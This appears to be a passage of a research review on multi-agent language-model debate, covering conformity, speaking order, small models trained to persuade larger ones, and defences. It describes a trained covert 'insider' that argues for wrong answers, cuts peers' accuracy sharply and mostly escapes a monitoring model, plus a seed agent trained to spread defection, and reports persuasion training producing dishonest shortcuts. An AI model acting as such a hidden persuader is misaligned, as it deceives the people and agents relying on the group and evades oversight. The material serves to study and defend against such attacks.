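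The effect of debate also depended on the task. Wynn and colleagues tried ten group make-ups, and debate lowered accuracy in all ten on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU and four on GSM8K. A reader can check a mathematical solution line by line, but has much less to check in the claim that a product that doesn't last has a reputation for "wearing out" rather than "falling apart".

Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to drop a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it. The researchers then told the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it. This did not reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases it increased them.

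Models differ widely in how readily they give up a correct answer, and size is a poor predictor of this. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, had agents defend the correct answer to MMLU questions against copies of themselves that argued for a wrong one. Against one opponent, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 gave up the correct answer in 18.4% of debates, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 in 18.0%, and GPT-4o-mini in 3.2%. These rates are probably inflated, because the prompt told every agent to be very open-minded. Three opponents were slightly less effective than one, so being outnumbered does not always make an agent more likely to give in.

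### Overturning a wrong majority

A group whose first vote is wrong can reach the right answer only if a member changes its vote. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles to measure how often that happens. Each puzzle has four to nine characters. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either, and the agents use the characters' statements to work out who is which. The agents discuss one character at a time and may revise their view of that character after hearing the other agents, so the experimenters can see every change of mind.

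Agents that began a round in a correct majority finished it with the right answer over 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority seldom recovered, and their ability made a large difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished with the right answer in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6%.

These figures explain why one strong member often can't correct a weak team. Suppose it is right and its two teammates are wrong. If each teammate independently has a 3.6% chance of switching to the right answer, the chance that at least one switches is about 7%, compared with 57% if each has a 34.4% chance. The strong member's arguments could be the same in both cases. The difference is whether its teammates can tell a good argument from a bad one, which fits the earlier finding that the receiver often matters more than the peer.

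Wu and colleagues found that teams rarely reversed a wrong majority, but that these reversals contributed more to a team's final accuracy than any other kind of change, and that their contribution grew as the puzzles got harder. Showing agents one another's confidence and adding a second pass of discussion made little difference.

### Who speaks first

In the standard protocol, all agents revise their answers at the same time. In a sequential debate, they speak in turn and each reads everything said so far, so only the first speaker gives an independent answer. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) used the sequential format with two copies of a weak model and one strong model, in ten pairings drawn from seven models. On four sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, the weak models averaged 41.3% alone and the strong ones 62.3%.

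Influence here is how often the group ended up with the strong model's answer on questions where the weak and strong models gave different answers when working alone. This is a different measure from the influence score in the labelling experiments. The strong agent won 79.8% of these disagreements when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Two weak agents that spoke first therefore won about four in ten disagreements with a model that was 21 points more accurate.

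The capability gap did matter. For a strong agent speaking last, each extra point of advantage in solo accuracy was associated with 0.9 points more influence, and the penalty for speaking last shrank as the gap grew. Weak agents therefore had the most to gain from speaking first when the gap was small.

Xu and colleagues then tried to restore the strong agent's influence by assigning personalities in the prompt, without changing the order. Low agreeableness was meant to make an agent resist others' views, and high agreeableness to make it accommodate them.

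| Setup | Disagreements won by the strong agent (%) | Group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent last, no personalities | 58.8 | 66.4 |
| Strong agent last and less agreeable | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Strong agent last and less agreeable, weak agents more agreeable | 71.4 | 67.2 |
| Strong agent first, no personalities | 79.8 | 68.8 |

Making the strong agent stubborn recovered most of the accuracy lost when it spoke last. Also making the weak agents more accommodating gave the strong agent even more influence, but accuracy fell by almost a point. Making only the weak agents more accommodating raised the strong agent's influence by 3.8 points and did not change accuracy. Instructing the strong agent to be agreeable did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 5.1 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that weak agents sometimes have useful information, which the team wastes if they defer too much.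 This is plausible, although the difference that supports it is small.

Even in the worse speaking order, the mixed team scored 66.4%, compared with 62.3% for the strong model working alone. Some of that gain could come from extra attempts rather than from the weaker partners. The strong model answered four times in the debate but only once alone, and no run tested it reconsidering four times by itself.

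Which agent goes first also matters when the agents have to combine what they know. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents the same maze with a different half of the squares hidden from each. The agents had to describe their halves to each other and agree on every move. The score was the fraction of the route they completed, where 1 means they reached the goal. When OpenAI's o3 was paired with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did.

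The transcripts suggest a reason. When o3 went first, it defined a coordinate system, fixed the starting square and asked for the missing information. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, it explained little more than the map's symbols, and o3 partly copied that style in its reply. o3 still proposed coordinates, but it planned only the next few steps and no longer tried to establish the whole map. The weaker model steered the stronger one by setting the style of the conversation, without disputing any answer. Details such as the coordinate system can decide the outcome. In another pair, one agent read (1,2) as row 1, column 2 and the other read it as column 1, row 2.

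Davidson and colleagues tested the explanation by swapping models partway through. A single opening message from o3, which had seen only its own half of the maze, substantially improved the performance of two weak models that then finished the task. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the two weak models had been talking. A designer who can afford only a few messages from an expensive model should probably use them at the start. One small model, Grok 3 mini, still performed well with weaker partners, and it challenged their wrong moves instead of deferring to them.

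### When debate corrects errors, and when it changes little

Some debates do correct far more answers than they spoil. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) paired two reasoning models on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Qwen3's accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4%, and that of a version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 78.0% to 87.5%. Qwen3, the stronger model, gained from a weaker partner of the same size, 32 billion parameters. Qwen3's largest gain, 8.8 points, came on the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened had things been different.

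The design helps explain the result. One model answers, the other looks for flaws, and they debate only if they disagree. Answers that both models accept are never reopened, which protects most of the right ones. On a yes-or-no question, two models that disagree can't both be wrong, so exactly half of the disputed answers are right. By the arithmetic above, a debate that starts at 50% can improve accuracy with only a slight tendency to favour the better argument. These questions also have formal solutions that a critic can check step by step.

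Debate improved results even more on the logic puzzles, for a similar reason. Wu and colleagues' teams completely solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69% afterwards. On eight-character puzzles, the figure rose from 3% to 36%. Teams that start with so few right answers have few to lose. The debate also had the agents work through each puzzle one character at a time. No solo run did the same, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the other agents.

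In a third kind of debate, about political and social opinions, members rarely change their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three recent models discuss 50 survey questions, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Some committees used a single model, and others mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling. Depending on the type of committee, members finished with their first choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

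The members' replies to each other were much less stable. When instructed to seek common ground, members expressed strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71–96% of replies, compared with 10–19% when instructed to stress-test each position. Qian also ran a version in which one member secretly had to oppose whatever the other had just argued. The share of replies that leaned toward disagreement rose from 26% to 76%. But only 7.7% of the members facing this opposition changed their option, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates, so anyone judging influence from the transcript alone would badly overestimate it.

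Members kept their answers in the ordinary debates partly because they already agreed so often. With no instruction about tone, 65–92% of replies expressed strong agreement, and a member whose peer shares its view has no reason to switch. The debates with forced opposition are a better test, and members mostly kept their answers there too. When members conceded outright to a peer's objection, they usually also changed their answers, but Qian recorded only 55 such concessions among the turns examined.

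This result doesn't contradict the losses that Wynn and colleagues measured, because the two experiments differ in almost every way. The survey questions have no correct answer that a peer could point out, and the models are about two years newer and reason at length before replying. Either difference could contribute to the stability, but the lack of a correct answer alone is probably not enough. Bilgin and colleagues ran debates with the same models on both MMLU and ambiguous cases from professional ethics. Against one opponent, Phi-4 gave way in 35% of the ethics debates, about twice its rate on MMLU, while Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini gave way slightly less often on ethics than on MMLU.

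Qian's explanation is that all the members work from the same prompt and much the same knowledge, so their arguments rarely contain anything the others have not already considered. Qian recommends giving members different information or tools, but has not tested this. The mazes, which use such a design, show that it has a drawback. Nearly all of the 32 models that Davidson and colleagues tested did worse sharing a maze with a copy of themselves than working alone.

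## Training a small model to persuade, and training others to resist it

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) instructed one agent in a debating group to argue for an incorrect option. The group's accuracy usually fell, by 10% to almost 40%.

That adversary was an ordinary model following a prompt. Since then, researchers have fine-tuned small models to change other models' answers, so we can estimate how much more persuasive specialization makes a model of a given size. They have also fine-tuned receivers to resist persuasion, which protects them from false claims but may also make them ignore true ones.

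### Trained persuaders on questions of opinion

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, as persuaders. Each tried to change the opinion of another model, the receiver, on contested claims, such as that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. A prompt made the receiver disagree with the claim at the start, and the persuader and receiver then took three turns each. Reinforcement learning rewarded the persuader when the receiver's agreement rose. The persuader also got a list of objections the receiver might hold and an estimate, from a separate small predictor, of how strongly the receiver held each one.

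Language models sometimes agree with both a claim and its opposite, so Han and colleagues asked the receiver about both. Let *s*(*Q*) be its rating of the claim, from 0 for "disagree" to 4 for "agree", and *s*(¬*Q*) its rating of the opposite claim. The agreement score is

*S* = 0.5 + [*s*(*Q*) − *s*(¬*Q*)]/8.

A receiver that rejects the claim and accepts its opposite scores 0, one that rates the two equally scores 0.5, and one that fully accepts the claim scores 1. The table gives the average rise in this score, multiplied by 100, across three collections of topics.

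| Persuader | Receiver: Qwen2.5-7B | Receiver: Llama 3.1 8B | Receiver: Phi-4 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 3.3 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.9 | 9.5 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 11.4 | 8.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

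Both persuaders practised on Qwen2.5-7B and became about twice as effective at persuading it, outperforming models many times their size. The trained Qwen persuader moved this receiver's average score from about 30 to about 49 on the 100-point scale, which is close to neutral rather than agreement with the claim.

Results against receivers not used in training depended on the persuader's starting model. The trained Llama persuader did well against all three. The trained Qwen persuader gained almost nothing against Phi-4, and every large model in the table did better against that receiver. As Han and colleagues claim, a 3-billion-parameter model can outperform GPT-4o on average, but some of what it learns seems specific to the audience it trained on.

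Training still made the Qwen persuader more effective against larger receivers. Its effect rose from 4.8 to 10.8 points against GPT-4o-mini and from 2.5 to 12.1 points against Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. However, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, so it is larger mainly in what it stores.

Telling a persuader what its receiver thinks helped only after the persuader was trained to use the information. The untrained Qwen model scored 8.4 without the objections and estimates and 8.2 with them. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 14.7 without the extra information and 19.2 with it. The estimates didn't need to be very accurate. The predictor chose the right one of five attitude levels only 60% of the time, yet replacing its guesses with the receiver's real attitudes added just 0.2 points.

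Other groups have reached compatible results. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports that even small models gain significantly from reinforcement learning. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) trained a persuader while probing the receiver's beliefs during each conversation. The persuader also worked on receivers it had not encountered in training.

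*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding models only for successful persuasion leads them to discover effective but dishonest shortcuts, and that this training can also weaken their ability to recognize fabricated claims. Training them first on examples of honest persuasion did not reliably solve the problem once reward training began. A developer who wants a small model to advise a larger one convincingly and honestly therefore can't reward it only for persuading the larger model.

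### One trained insider among three larger agents

Opinion questions have no correct answers, so a shift in agreement can't show whether persuasion made the receiver's answers worse. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) used questions with correct answers, taken from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Three agents running on Qwen3.5-9B debated each question with an insider running on Qwen3-4B, a fourth participant with a hidden goal. The experimenters picked a wrong option at random for each question, and the insider argued for it through all three rounds.

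Only the three larger agents' final answers counted toward the result, so the insider could affect it only by changing those answers. This makes the setup a cleaner test of steering than a game in which the small agent also votes.

The insider had no access to the other agents' weights, but it had their instructions and records of earlier debates. Ju and colleagues used these records to build a simulation of the other agents, and trained the insider mostly against it. The insider also used the simulation during live debates to choose among several draft messages.

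They compared it with earlier persuaders, including the trained Qwen model from *ToMAP*. The strongest was P-RL, a 3-billion-parameter model that Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues trained for *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026). The table shows results for 400 questions, each debated three times.

| Insider | Accuracy of the three larger agents (%) |
|---|---|
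| None | 68.9 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 61.0 |
| *ToMAP* persuader (3B) | 60.1 |
| P-RL (3B) | 42.8 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, sending its first draft | 31.9 |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, choosing among drafts | 25.4 |

An untrained 4-billion-parameter insider lowered the group's accuracy by about 8 points, while the same model with training and a choice of drafts lowered it by 43.5. Specialization therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of that larger drop, and most of its effect came from training. Giving the untrained model a choice of drafts lowered the group's accuracy only to 55.2%.

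The *ToMAP* persuader had moved opinions further than GPT-4o did, but here it was hardly more effective than the untrained insider. It had trained on contested opinions and on one receiver at a time, and it started from an older and slightly smaller model. The comparison therefore doesn't show why it did little better, but a high score in one kind of persuasion is still poor evidence of skill in another.

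P-RL shows a milder version of the same pattern. It trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On 50 TruthfulQA questions it had not seen, with each insider limited to one short draft per turn, P-RL reduced accuracy from 65.6% to 28.7% and the new insider reduced it to 25.6%. The difference between them is too small to matter with so few questions. On medical licensing questions, which were new to both, P-RL in its full form reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 45.3%, and the new insider, choosing among drafts, reduced it to 33.7%. P-RL also needed about 52,000 live practice conversations, while the new insider needed about 3,000 recorded debates and 3,000 live ones.

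The new insider's skill did not depend much on the subject. The larger agents lost between 38 and 53 points on four sets of questions that the insider had never trained on, which covered misconceptions, graduate-level science, logic and medicine. Rewording the larger agents' instructions reduced the effect by about a tenth. A monitoring model that read the finished debates failed to identify the trained insider in most of them.

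One of the three larger agents had instructions to be extremely suggestible, which probably made the group easier to persuade than it would be in a real system. But that can't explain the whole result. The three agents averaged 25.4% accuracy, so even if the suggestible one had been wrong every time, the other two, which had neutral instructions, were right only about 38% of the time.

The debate format may have mattered more. Each agent had to reply with one to three sentences of argument and an answer, which left little room to check anything. In one debate, an agent that had correctly added 1, 2, 3 and 4 to get 10 changed its answer to 12 after reading the insider's message. An agent that worked through the addition before replying would probably not have made that mistake. In tests by Soffer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning also made models less likely to follow peers that were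 wrong. Ju and colleagues did not test agents with tools such as a calculator or a search engine.

### Targets and positions where the insider failed

To see whether the attack works on other models, Ju and colleagues used a different task. The agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 20, see one another's numbers and messages, and try to settle on the same number within ten rounds. The insider, trained separately for this game, tries to stop them from agreeing.

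Three Qwen3.5-9B agents agreed in 45.8% of games without an insider, 32.4% with an untrained insider and 14.0% with the trained one. They agreed in 24.4% of games when the insider always named whichever end of the scale was further from the others' average. Preventing agreement therefore takes much less skill than winning support for a particular wrong answer.

The researchers then placed the same trained insider, without further practice, among six other models. The table shows how often the group agreed.

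| Model running the other agents | No insider (%) | Untrained insider (%) | Trained insider (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.5 | 43.9 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 93.6 | 59.4 | 47.3 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 92.1 | 56.1 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.6 | 43.2 | 26.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.1 | 78.5 | 75.3 |

The larger receivers were more vulnerable than the smaller ones to the trained insider, but size made little difference against the untrained insider. Qwen2.5-32B has eight times as many parameters as the insider, but it was harmed far more by the trained insider than the 14-billion-parameter model from the same release was. The two Mistral models show the same pattern, although they come from different releases. Against the untrained insider, the larger and smaller models in each family were within 6 points of each other.

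Larger models may respond more closely to a message's content, which would make a well-chosen message more effective, but the experiment didn't test that. The task also limits the conclusion, because a group can settle on a number only if its members accommodate one another, and no number is true or false. A model that moves toward a peer's number is cooperating as instructed rather than believing a false claim.

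Gemma 3 12B was the clear exception. The trained insider reduced its rate of agreement by 19 points, but so did the insider before reinforcement learning, so that stage added nothing. Gemma's skill at the game can't explain its resistance, because Qwen2.5-32B coordinated equally well without an insider, yet its agreement rate fell almost four times as much with one. Ju and colleagues don't identify the cause.

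The insider also failed in some positions. The researchers arranged five ordinary agents and the insider in networks where each member could read only its immediate neighbours. An insider linked to all five others reduced agreement by about 21 points. An insider at the end of a chain did no harm, but there was almost no agreement to disrupt, since chains agreed in under 3% of games even without an insider.

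Games in a star-shaped network give better evidence. Every agent in such a network communicates only with a central one, which here was told to be stubborn. The group agreed in 88.1% of games when the insider was at an outer point of the star, compared with 80.4% when an ordinary agent was there. The insider could address only the central agent, which hardly changed its position, so the insider's influence didn't reach the others. This insider had never trained in such networks, and one that had might do better.

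Adding agents or rounds did not remove the effect. With eight ordinary agents and 50 rounds, the group agreed in 55.4% of games without the insider and in 38.4% with it.

### Filtering messages and training the receivers

Ju and colleagues tested three defences that filter the messages each agent reads. Without defences, the attack cut the agents' score in the debates from 68.9% to 25.4%. All three defences raised the score, but none brought it close to the original level.

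The best filter dropped the dissenting answer with the least support and brought accuracy to 46.1%. It is suited to defending against an insider that starts out alone, but once the insider has won over another agent, its answer may no longer have the least support. Another filter used a model to score every reply and could remove one that scored below the reader's own, which brought accuracy to 36.8%. The third hid replies written by agents that were less confident than the reader, measuring confidence by the probabilities the writer's model gave its own answer. Accuracy with that filter was 32.3%.

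None of the filters noticeably reduced accuracy when there was no attack. They might reduce it in a group whose members know different things, as in Anthropic's experiment with split information, because a rule that discards the least supported answer could discard the correct one. In the number game, however, the scoring filter cut honest groups' rate of agreement from 45.8% to 25.1%.

Training the receivers worked much better. The researchers ran the insider against the larger agents and recorded what each agent had read whenever it was under attack. At each of these points, they sampled several replies from the agent's model and checked which ones matched the answer the agent had given in the same round of a debate on the same question without the insider. They then fine-tuned the model to prefer those replies to the ones where the insider had changed the answer.

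The retrained agents scored 68.8% under attack and 71.3% without one. They were trained on messages from an earlier version of the insider, but they also resisted the final version and P-RL, which lowered their accuracy only to 68.1%. They had therefore learned something more general than how to recognize one model's style.

The researchers acknowledge, however, that they trained the insider only against agents with no defence and never retrained it against the hardened ones. A real attacker with access to the hardened system could repeat the training process that had lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 25.4%. The 68.8% figure measures accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and accuracy could be much lower against one who adapts to it.

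### Why resistance is the wrong target on its own

This defence trains an agent to give the answer it would have given if the insider had been absent, whether that answer was right or wrong. The training data is easy to collect because it doesn't require the correct answers, but an agent that would have been wrong learns to keep its wrong answer.

In the attacks used for training, the insider always argued for a false answer. The agents may have learned to judge its arguments more carefully, or to ignore any member who argues forcefully against the rest. Both habits would protect them equally well in these debates, but the second would also lead them to dismiss a lone member who was right. Ju and colleagues report no test with such a member.

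The 71.3% accuracy without an attack is reassuring but not conclusive, because agents that mostly ignore one another can still do well as a group, as simple voting did in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

Resistance measures how rarely a model gives up its answer under pressure. Discrimination measures how much more readily it changes its answer in response to a true claim than to a false one. A model that never changes its mind has perfect resistance but no discrimination.

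*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measures the two separately with a framework called DuET-PD. A model first answers a multiple-choice question, then faces three turns of arguments for either the correct answer or a wrong one. The experiments covered nine models and used questions from MMLU-Pro and a safety benchmark.

GPT-4o initially answered 55.9% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Three misleading turns lowered its accuracy to 27.3%, while three corrective turns raised it to 93.5%. It thus abandoned 51% of its right answers when a persuader argued against them, and corrected 85% of its wrong answers when a persuader argued for the right one. The 34-point difference roughly measures how well it distinguishes corrective arguments from misleading ones.

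These figures make it possible to estimate when GPT-4o should listen. Suppose a peer argues for the right answer on a share *r* of questions and for a wrong one on the rest, and is equally insistent in both cases. GPT-4o's final accuracy in per cent would be

93.5*r* + 27.3(1 − *r*),

which equals its starting accuracy when *r* is about 0.43. It gains from a peer that is right more often than that and loses from one that is right less often. A model with perfect resistance would stay at 55.9% in every case.

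Perfect resistance keeps GPT-4o from losing almost 29 points of accuracy to an attacker who is always wrong. But when the peer is right 80% of the time, GPT-4o reaches about 80% by listening, and perfect resistance would lower its accuracy by 24 points. Whether hardening helps therefore depends on which peers the model will meet, and a developer often can't know that in advance. Getting better at telling good advice from bad would help with both peers. GPT-4o has plenty of room to improve at this, because a model that simply copied the second peer would also reach 80%.

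*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) showed how one-sided training backfires and proposed persuasion-balanced training instead. This method teaches a model to accept persuasion when its partner is right and resist it when its partner is wrong.

The same idea could extend Ju and colleagues' defence. Some of the training debates would include a fourth member who is right while the other three are wrong, and the training would favour replies that move toward that member. This would require questions with known answers, which the existing method does not need. Agents would also have a reason to examine a dissenter's argument, since refusing every dissenter would no longer earn the best result.

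*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tracks the turn at which a model begins to yield to persuasion. It also tries training models to recognize persuasive tactics and keep their correct answers. This training targets resistance, but a model can recognize a tactic without knowing whether the claim is false. DuET-PD uses established persuasion techniques in both its corrective and its misleading conversations, so a model that distrusted those techniques in general would also reject true corrections.

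### Whether larger targets would hold out

Most of these targets are small by current standards. Ju and colleagues' models ranged from 7 to 32 billion parameters. The largest open model in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* had 72 billion, and the largest that Han and colleagues tested had 80 billion. The commercial models in some experiments were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are several generations old. None of these experiments tested a trained small persuader against a current frontier model.

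*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) studied a related problem, in which one model tries to make another break its safety rules. It found that the attacker succeeds less often as the target becomes more capable than the attacker. This suggests that a large enough gap in capability would protect the target, but it seems to conflict with the number game, in which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen was easier to disrupt than the 14-billion-parameter one.

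Both results could be correct. A capability gap measured by general ability leaves out an attacker's gains from specialized training, and in the debates that training mattered far more than the insider's starting ability. A 4-billion-parameter model with thousands of practice debates may be a much stronger opponent than you would expect from its general test scores. Training could make a small agent more influential whatever the size of the gap, even if its influence still declines as the gap grows.

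The two kinds of attack also differ in the behaviour the attacker is trying to produce. In red-teaming, the attacker wants behaviour that developers have specifically trained the target to refuse, and the strongest models have probably had the most of that training. In a debate or a coordination game, each agent has instructions to take its peers' messages into account, so changing its answer is part of the task and the target has no rule against it.

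The results from Smith and colleagues partly fit this distinction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly held firm when it could check claims against a written policy, but gave way more often in code reviews, where it often couldn't check them. If a small model trained to persuade can sway a frontier model, it will probably be on claims the larger model can't check.

A direct test would be to train the same small persuader separately against every size of model in a single family, then measure how well it persuades them of true and false claims. That would show how quickly the advantage from training shrinks as the target gets larger, and whether larger models become better at judging claims or merely harder to persuade.

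## Fine-tuned agents that spread cooperation or defection through a group

A developer fine-tunes a seed agent and places it in a group of unmodified agents to spread a disposition, such as a readiness to cooperate. This task is broader than that of the persuaders Ju and colleagues trained, which argued for one wrong answer at a time. Experimenters study seed agents with social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

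In the main example, Hsing and colleagues trained an agent that raised cooperation in a team of five from 24.8% to 62.2%. They call this effect alignment propagation and conclude that a developer may need to train only a few well-placed agents in a system. To judge that conclusion, readers need to know how the game works and how much the agent's own vote, one of five, would have changed the cooperation rate without influencing the other agents.

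### The Red-Black Game

Two teams of five play ten rounds. In each round, both teams choose black (cooperate) or red (defect) at the same time. The table shows the points, with the team's own score first.

| | Rival team cooperates | Rival team defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own team cooperates | +3, +3 | −6, +6 |
| Own team defects | +6, −6 | −3, −3 |

In an ordinary round, a team scores 3 more points by defecting, whatever its rival does. But if both teams defect, each loses 3 points instead of gaining the 3 it would have earned had both cooperated. Points count triple in round 5, fivefold in round 8 and tenfold in round 10, so the ten rounds are worth 25 ordinary ones, and the two teams can earn at most 150 points between them.

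Before each choice, team members take turns recommending an option and giving their reasons. They then vote simultaneously, and the majority decides. The software then deletes the discussion and keeps only the results, so a seed has to make its case again in every round.

The game has eight versions, most of them framed as stories about topics such as vaccine sharing or climate policy. Hsing and colleagues used five for training and kept three for testing: one with only points, one about tariffs, and one about two engineering teams sharing graphics processors.

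In the last two versions, agents are instructed to maximize the combined result for both sides. An agent that follows this instruction faces no dilemma, because cooperating adds 6 points to the combined score whether the rival cooperates or defects. The stories also encourage defection, with warnings about looking weak and a secondary goal of protecting one's own side. In these two versions, a cooperative seed therefore mostly persuades its teammates to follow their main instruction, which is probably easier than persuading agents instructed to maximize their own score.

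### Training the seed

Hsing and colleagues compared seven models and chose the one with the lowest average combined score, Qwen3-14B (25 out of 150), to train as the seed. It learned from Kimi-K2, a larger model that had the highest score (127).

They simulated 10,000 games against rivals with fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other team's last move. At many points in these games, they had Kimi-K2 write an ideal contribution to the discussion. They told it to analyze the game state, respond to earlier speakers, argue from the welfare of both teams, and keep recommending cooperation even after the rival had exploited it. Every example had to end with a vote to cooperate. They then removed examples that reasoned about retaliation and fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on the rest.

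The training barely changed scores on two standard tests. The seed and the original model differed by one question out of 1,319 in school mathematics and scored the same in programming. Someone who screened agents with ordinary benchmarks would not notice the training.

Hsing and colleagues also replaced the seed with larger models. Kimi-K2, the seed's teacher, raised cooperation less than the seed did, even with a prompt telling it to value everyone's welfare equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised cooperation less than the seed when it had only the game's instructions, but more when it also had the cooperative prompt. The prompted Gemini is the fair comparison because the unprompted one had no instruction to promote cooperation. Fine-tuning therefore brought a 14-billion-parameter model close to a frontier model at this task, though the prompted frontier model still raised cooperation more.

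### How much one vote explains

Three seeds in a team of five hold a majority and can decide every round alone, so only the conditions with one or two seeds can show influence on the other agents. Even in those conditions, the seeds' own votes raise the team's cooperation rate.

A simple model gives a rough size for that effect. Suppose each unmodified agent votes independently and cooperates with probability *q*. A team of five that cooperates in 24.8% of rounds has a *q* of about 0.36. If an agent that always votes to cooperate replaces one member, the team needs only two more votes from the other four. The probability of getting them is

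1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ − 4*q*(1 − *q*)³,

or about 45%. The table compares such estimates with the observed rates, averaged over the test stories where Hsing and colleagues report several.

| Unmodified teammates | Seeds | Cooperation without seeds (%) | Expected from votes alone (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1 cooperative | 25 | 45 | 62 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 cooperative | 25 | 74 | 82 |
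| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 cooperative | 65 | 80 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 defecting | 62 | 42 | 13 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 1 cooperative | 41 | 61 | 66 |

The estimates are probably too high because teammates hear one another before they vote. This tends to make them vote together, so a fixed vote decides fewer rounds. If the other four always voted as a block, one seed's vote would never change the result. For two seeds among Mistral agents, the same kind of calculation predicts 84%, but the teams reached only 72%.

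The best evidence of influence comes from the defecting seed, which Hsing and colleagues made by having the same teacher write arguments for defection. It cut cooperation among Llama agents from 62% to 13%, a much larger drop than its own vote could explain. The cooperative seed also moved Llama and Qwen agents further than its vote alone would have.

Mistral Small is the only target larger than the seed, and its result is weak. One seed raised cooperation from 36% to 79% in the bare game, from 46% to 66% in the tariff story and from 42% to 52% in the processor story. The average is only 5 points above the estimate for the seed's vote alone, while results within each story varied by 11 to 17 points between runs. The seed may have influenced Mistral, but it's impossible to separate that influence from the effect of the seed's own vote with these data.

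### One seed, several different results

The headline figure of 62.2% is an average over stories with very different results. In separate runs with five-member teams, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in the processor story but only from 32% to 36% in the tariff story. In a third experiment, cooperation in teams with one seed had reached 92.6% before the experimenters removed the seed. That figure is higher partly because they waited until cooperation was high and stable before removing it.

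In the tariff story, one seed barely affected a team of five, but it raised cooperation from 40% to 98% in a team of ten and from 52% to 100% in a team of fifteen. Under the independent-vote model, a single vote would add about 10 points in the team of fifteen, so most of that 48-point rise would have to come from influence.

Hsing and colleagues suggest that in a larger team, more members hear each argument, and those who accept it repeat it. This is possible, but a larger team also contains more unmodified agents arguing for tariffs, so it isn't obvious why a seed that fails with four listeners should succeed almost perfectly with nine. Each figure comes from five games, and this jump needs replication more than any other result in the paper.

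Fine-tuning on unrelated material also had some effect. One control agent, trained with the same method on general reasoning problems, raised cooperation from 25% to 41%, while two to five control agents produced rates of 29–35%. The lower rates with more agents suggest that the 41% was partly chance. If it was not, the cooperative training itself accounts for the rise from 41% to 62%, a little over half the headline gain. Still, not all fine-tuning makes a team cooperative. Teams made up entirely of control agents cooperated in 31% of rounds, compared with 95.6% for teams made up entirely of cooperative seeds.

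### What the muted test measured

Reported cooperation fell from 62% to 38% when the seed could announce its vote but not give reasons. On that basis, about 24 points of the gain are attributed to the seed's arguments and 13 to its vote.

The results with more seeds make that split doubtful. Teams with three or four muted seeds had a reported cooperation rate of 50%. But three seeds that always vote to cooperate are a majority, so their team should cooperate in every round. The two teams' combined score in these conditions was exactly zero.

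Both figures make sense if the muted test averaged over the two teams, with the seeded team always cooperating and its rival always defecting. Cooperation would then average 50%, and the +6 and −6 from each round would sum to zero. According to an appendix, the main experiments did use a rival that always defects.

The other rows support this explanation. Against such a rival, the seeded team's cooperation rate is twice the reported average. The combined score provides a separate estimate of that rate, because it falls by 6 points times the round's multiplier each time the seeded team defects. The score would be −150 if the team defected in every round.

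| Muted seeds | Reported cooperation (%) | Implied rate for the seeded team (%) | Combined score | Rate implied by the score (%) | Rate with normal discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 76 | −31 | 79 | 62 |
| 2 | 44 | 88 | −13 | 91 | 82 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 89 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 98 |

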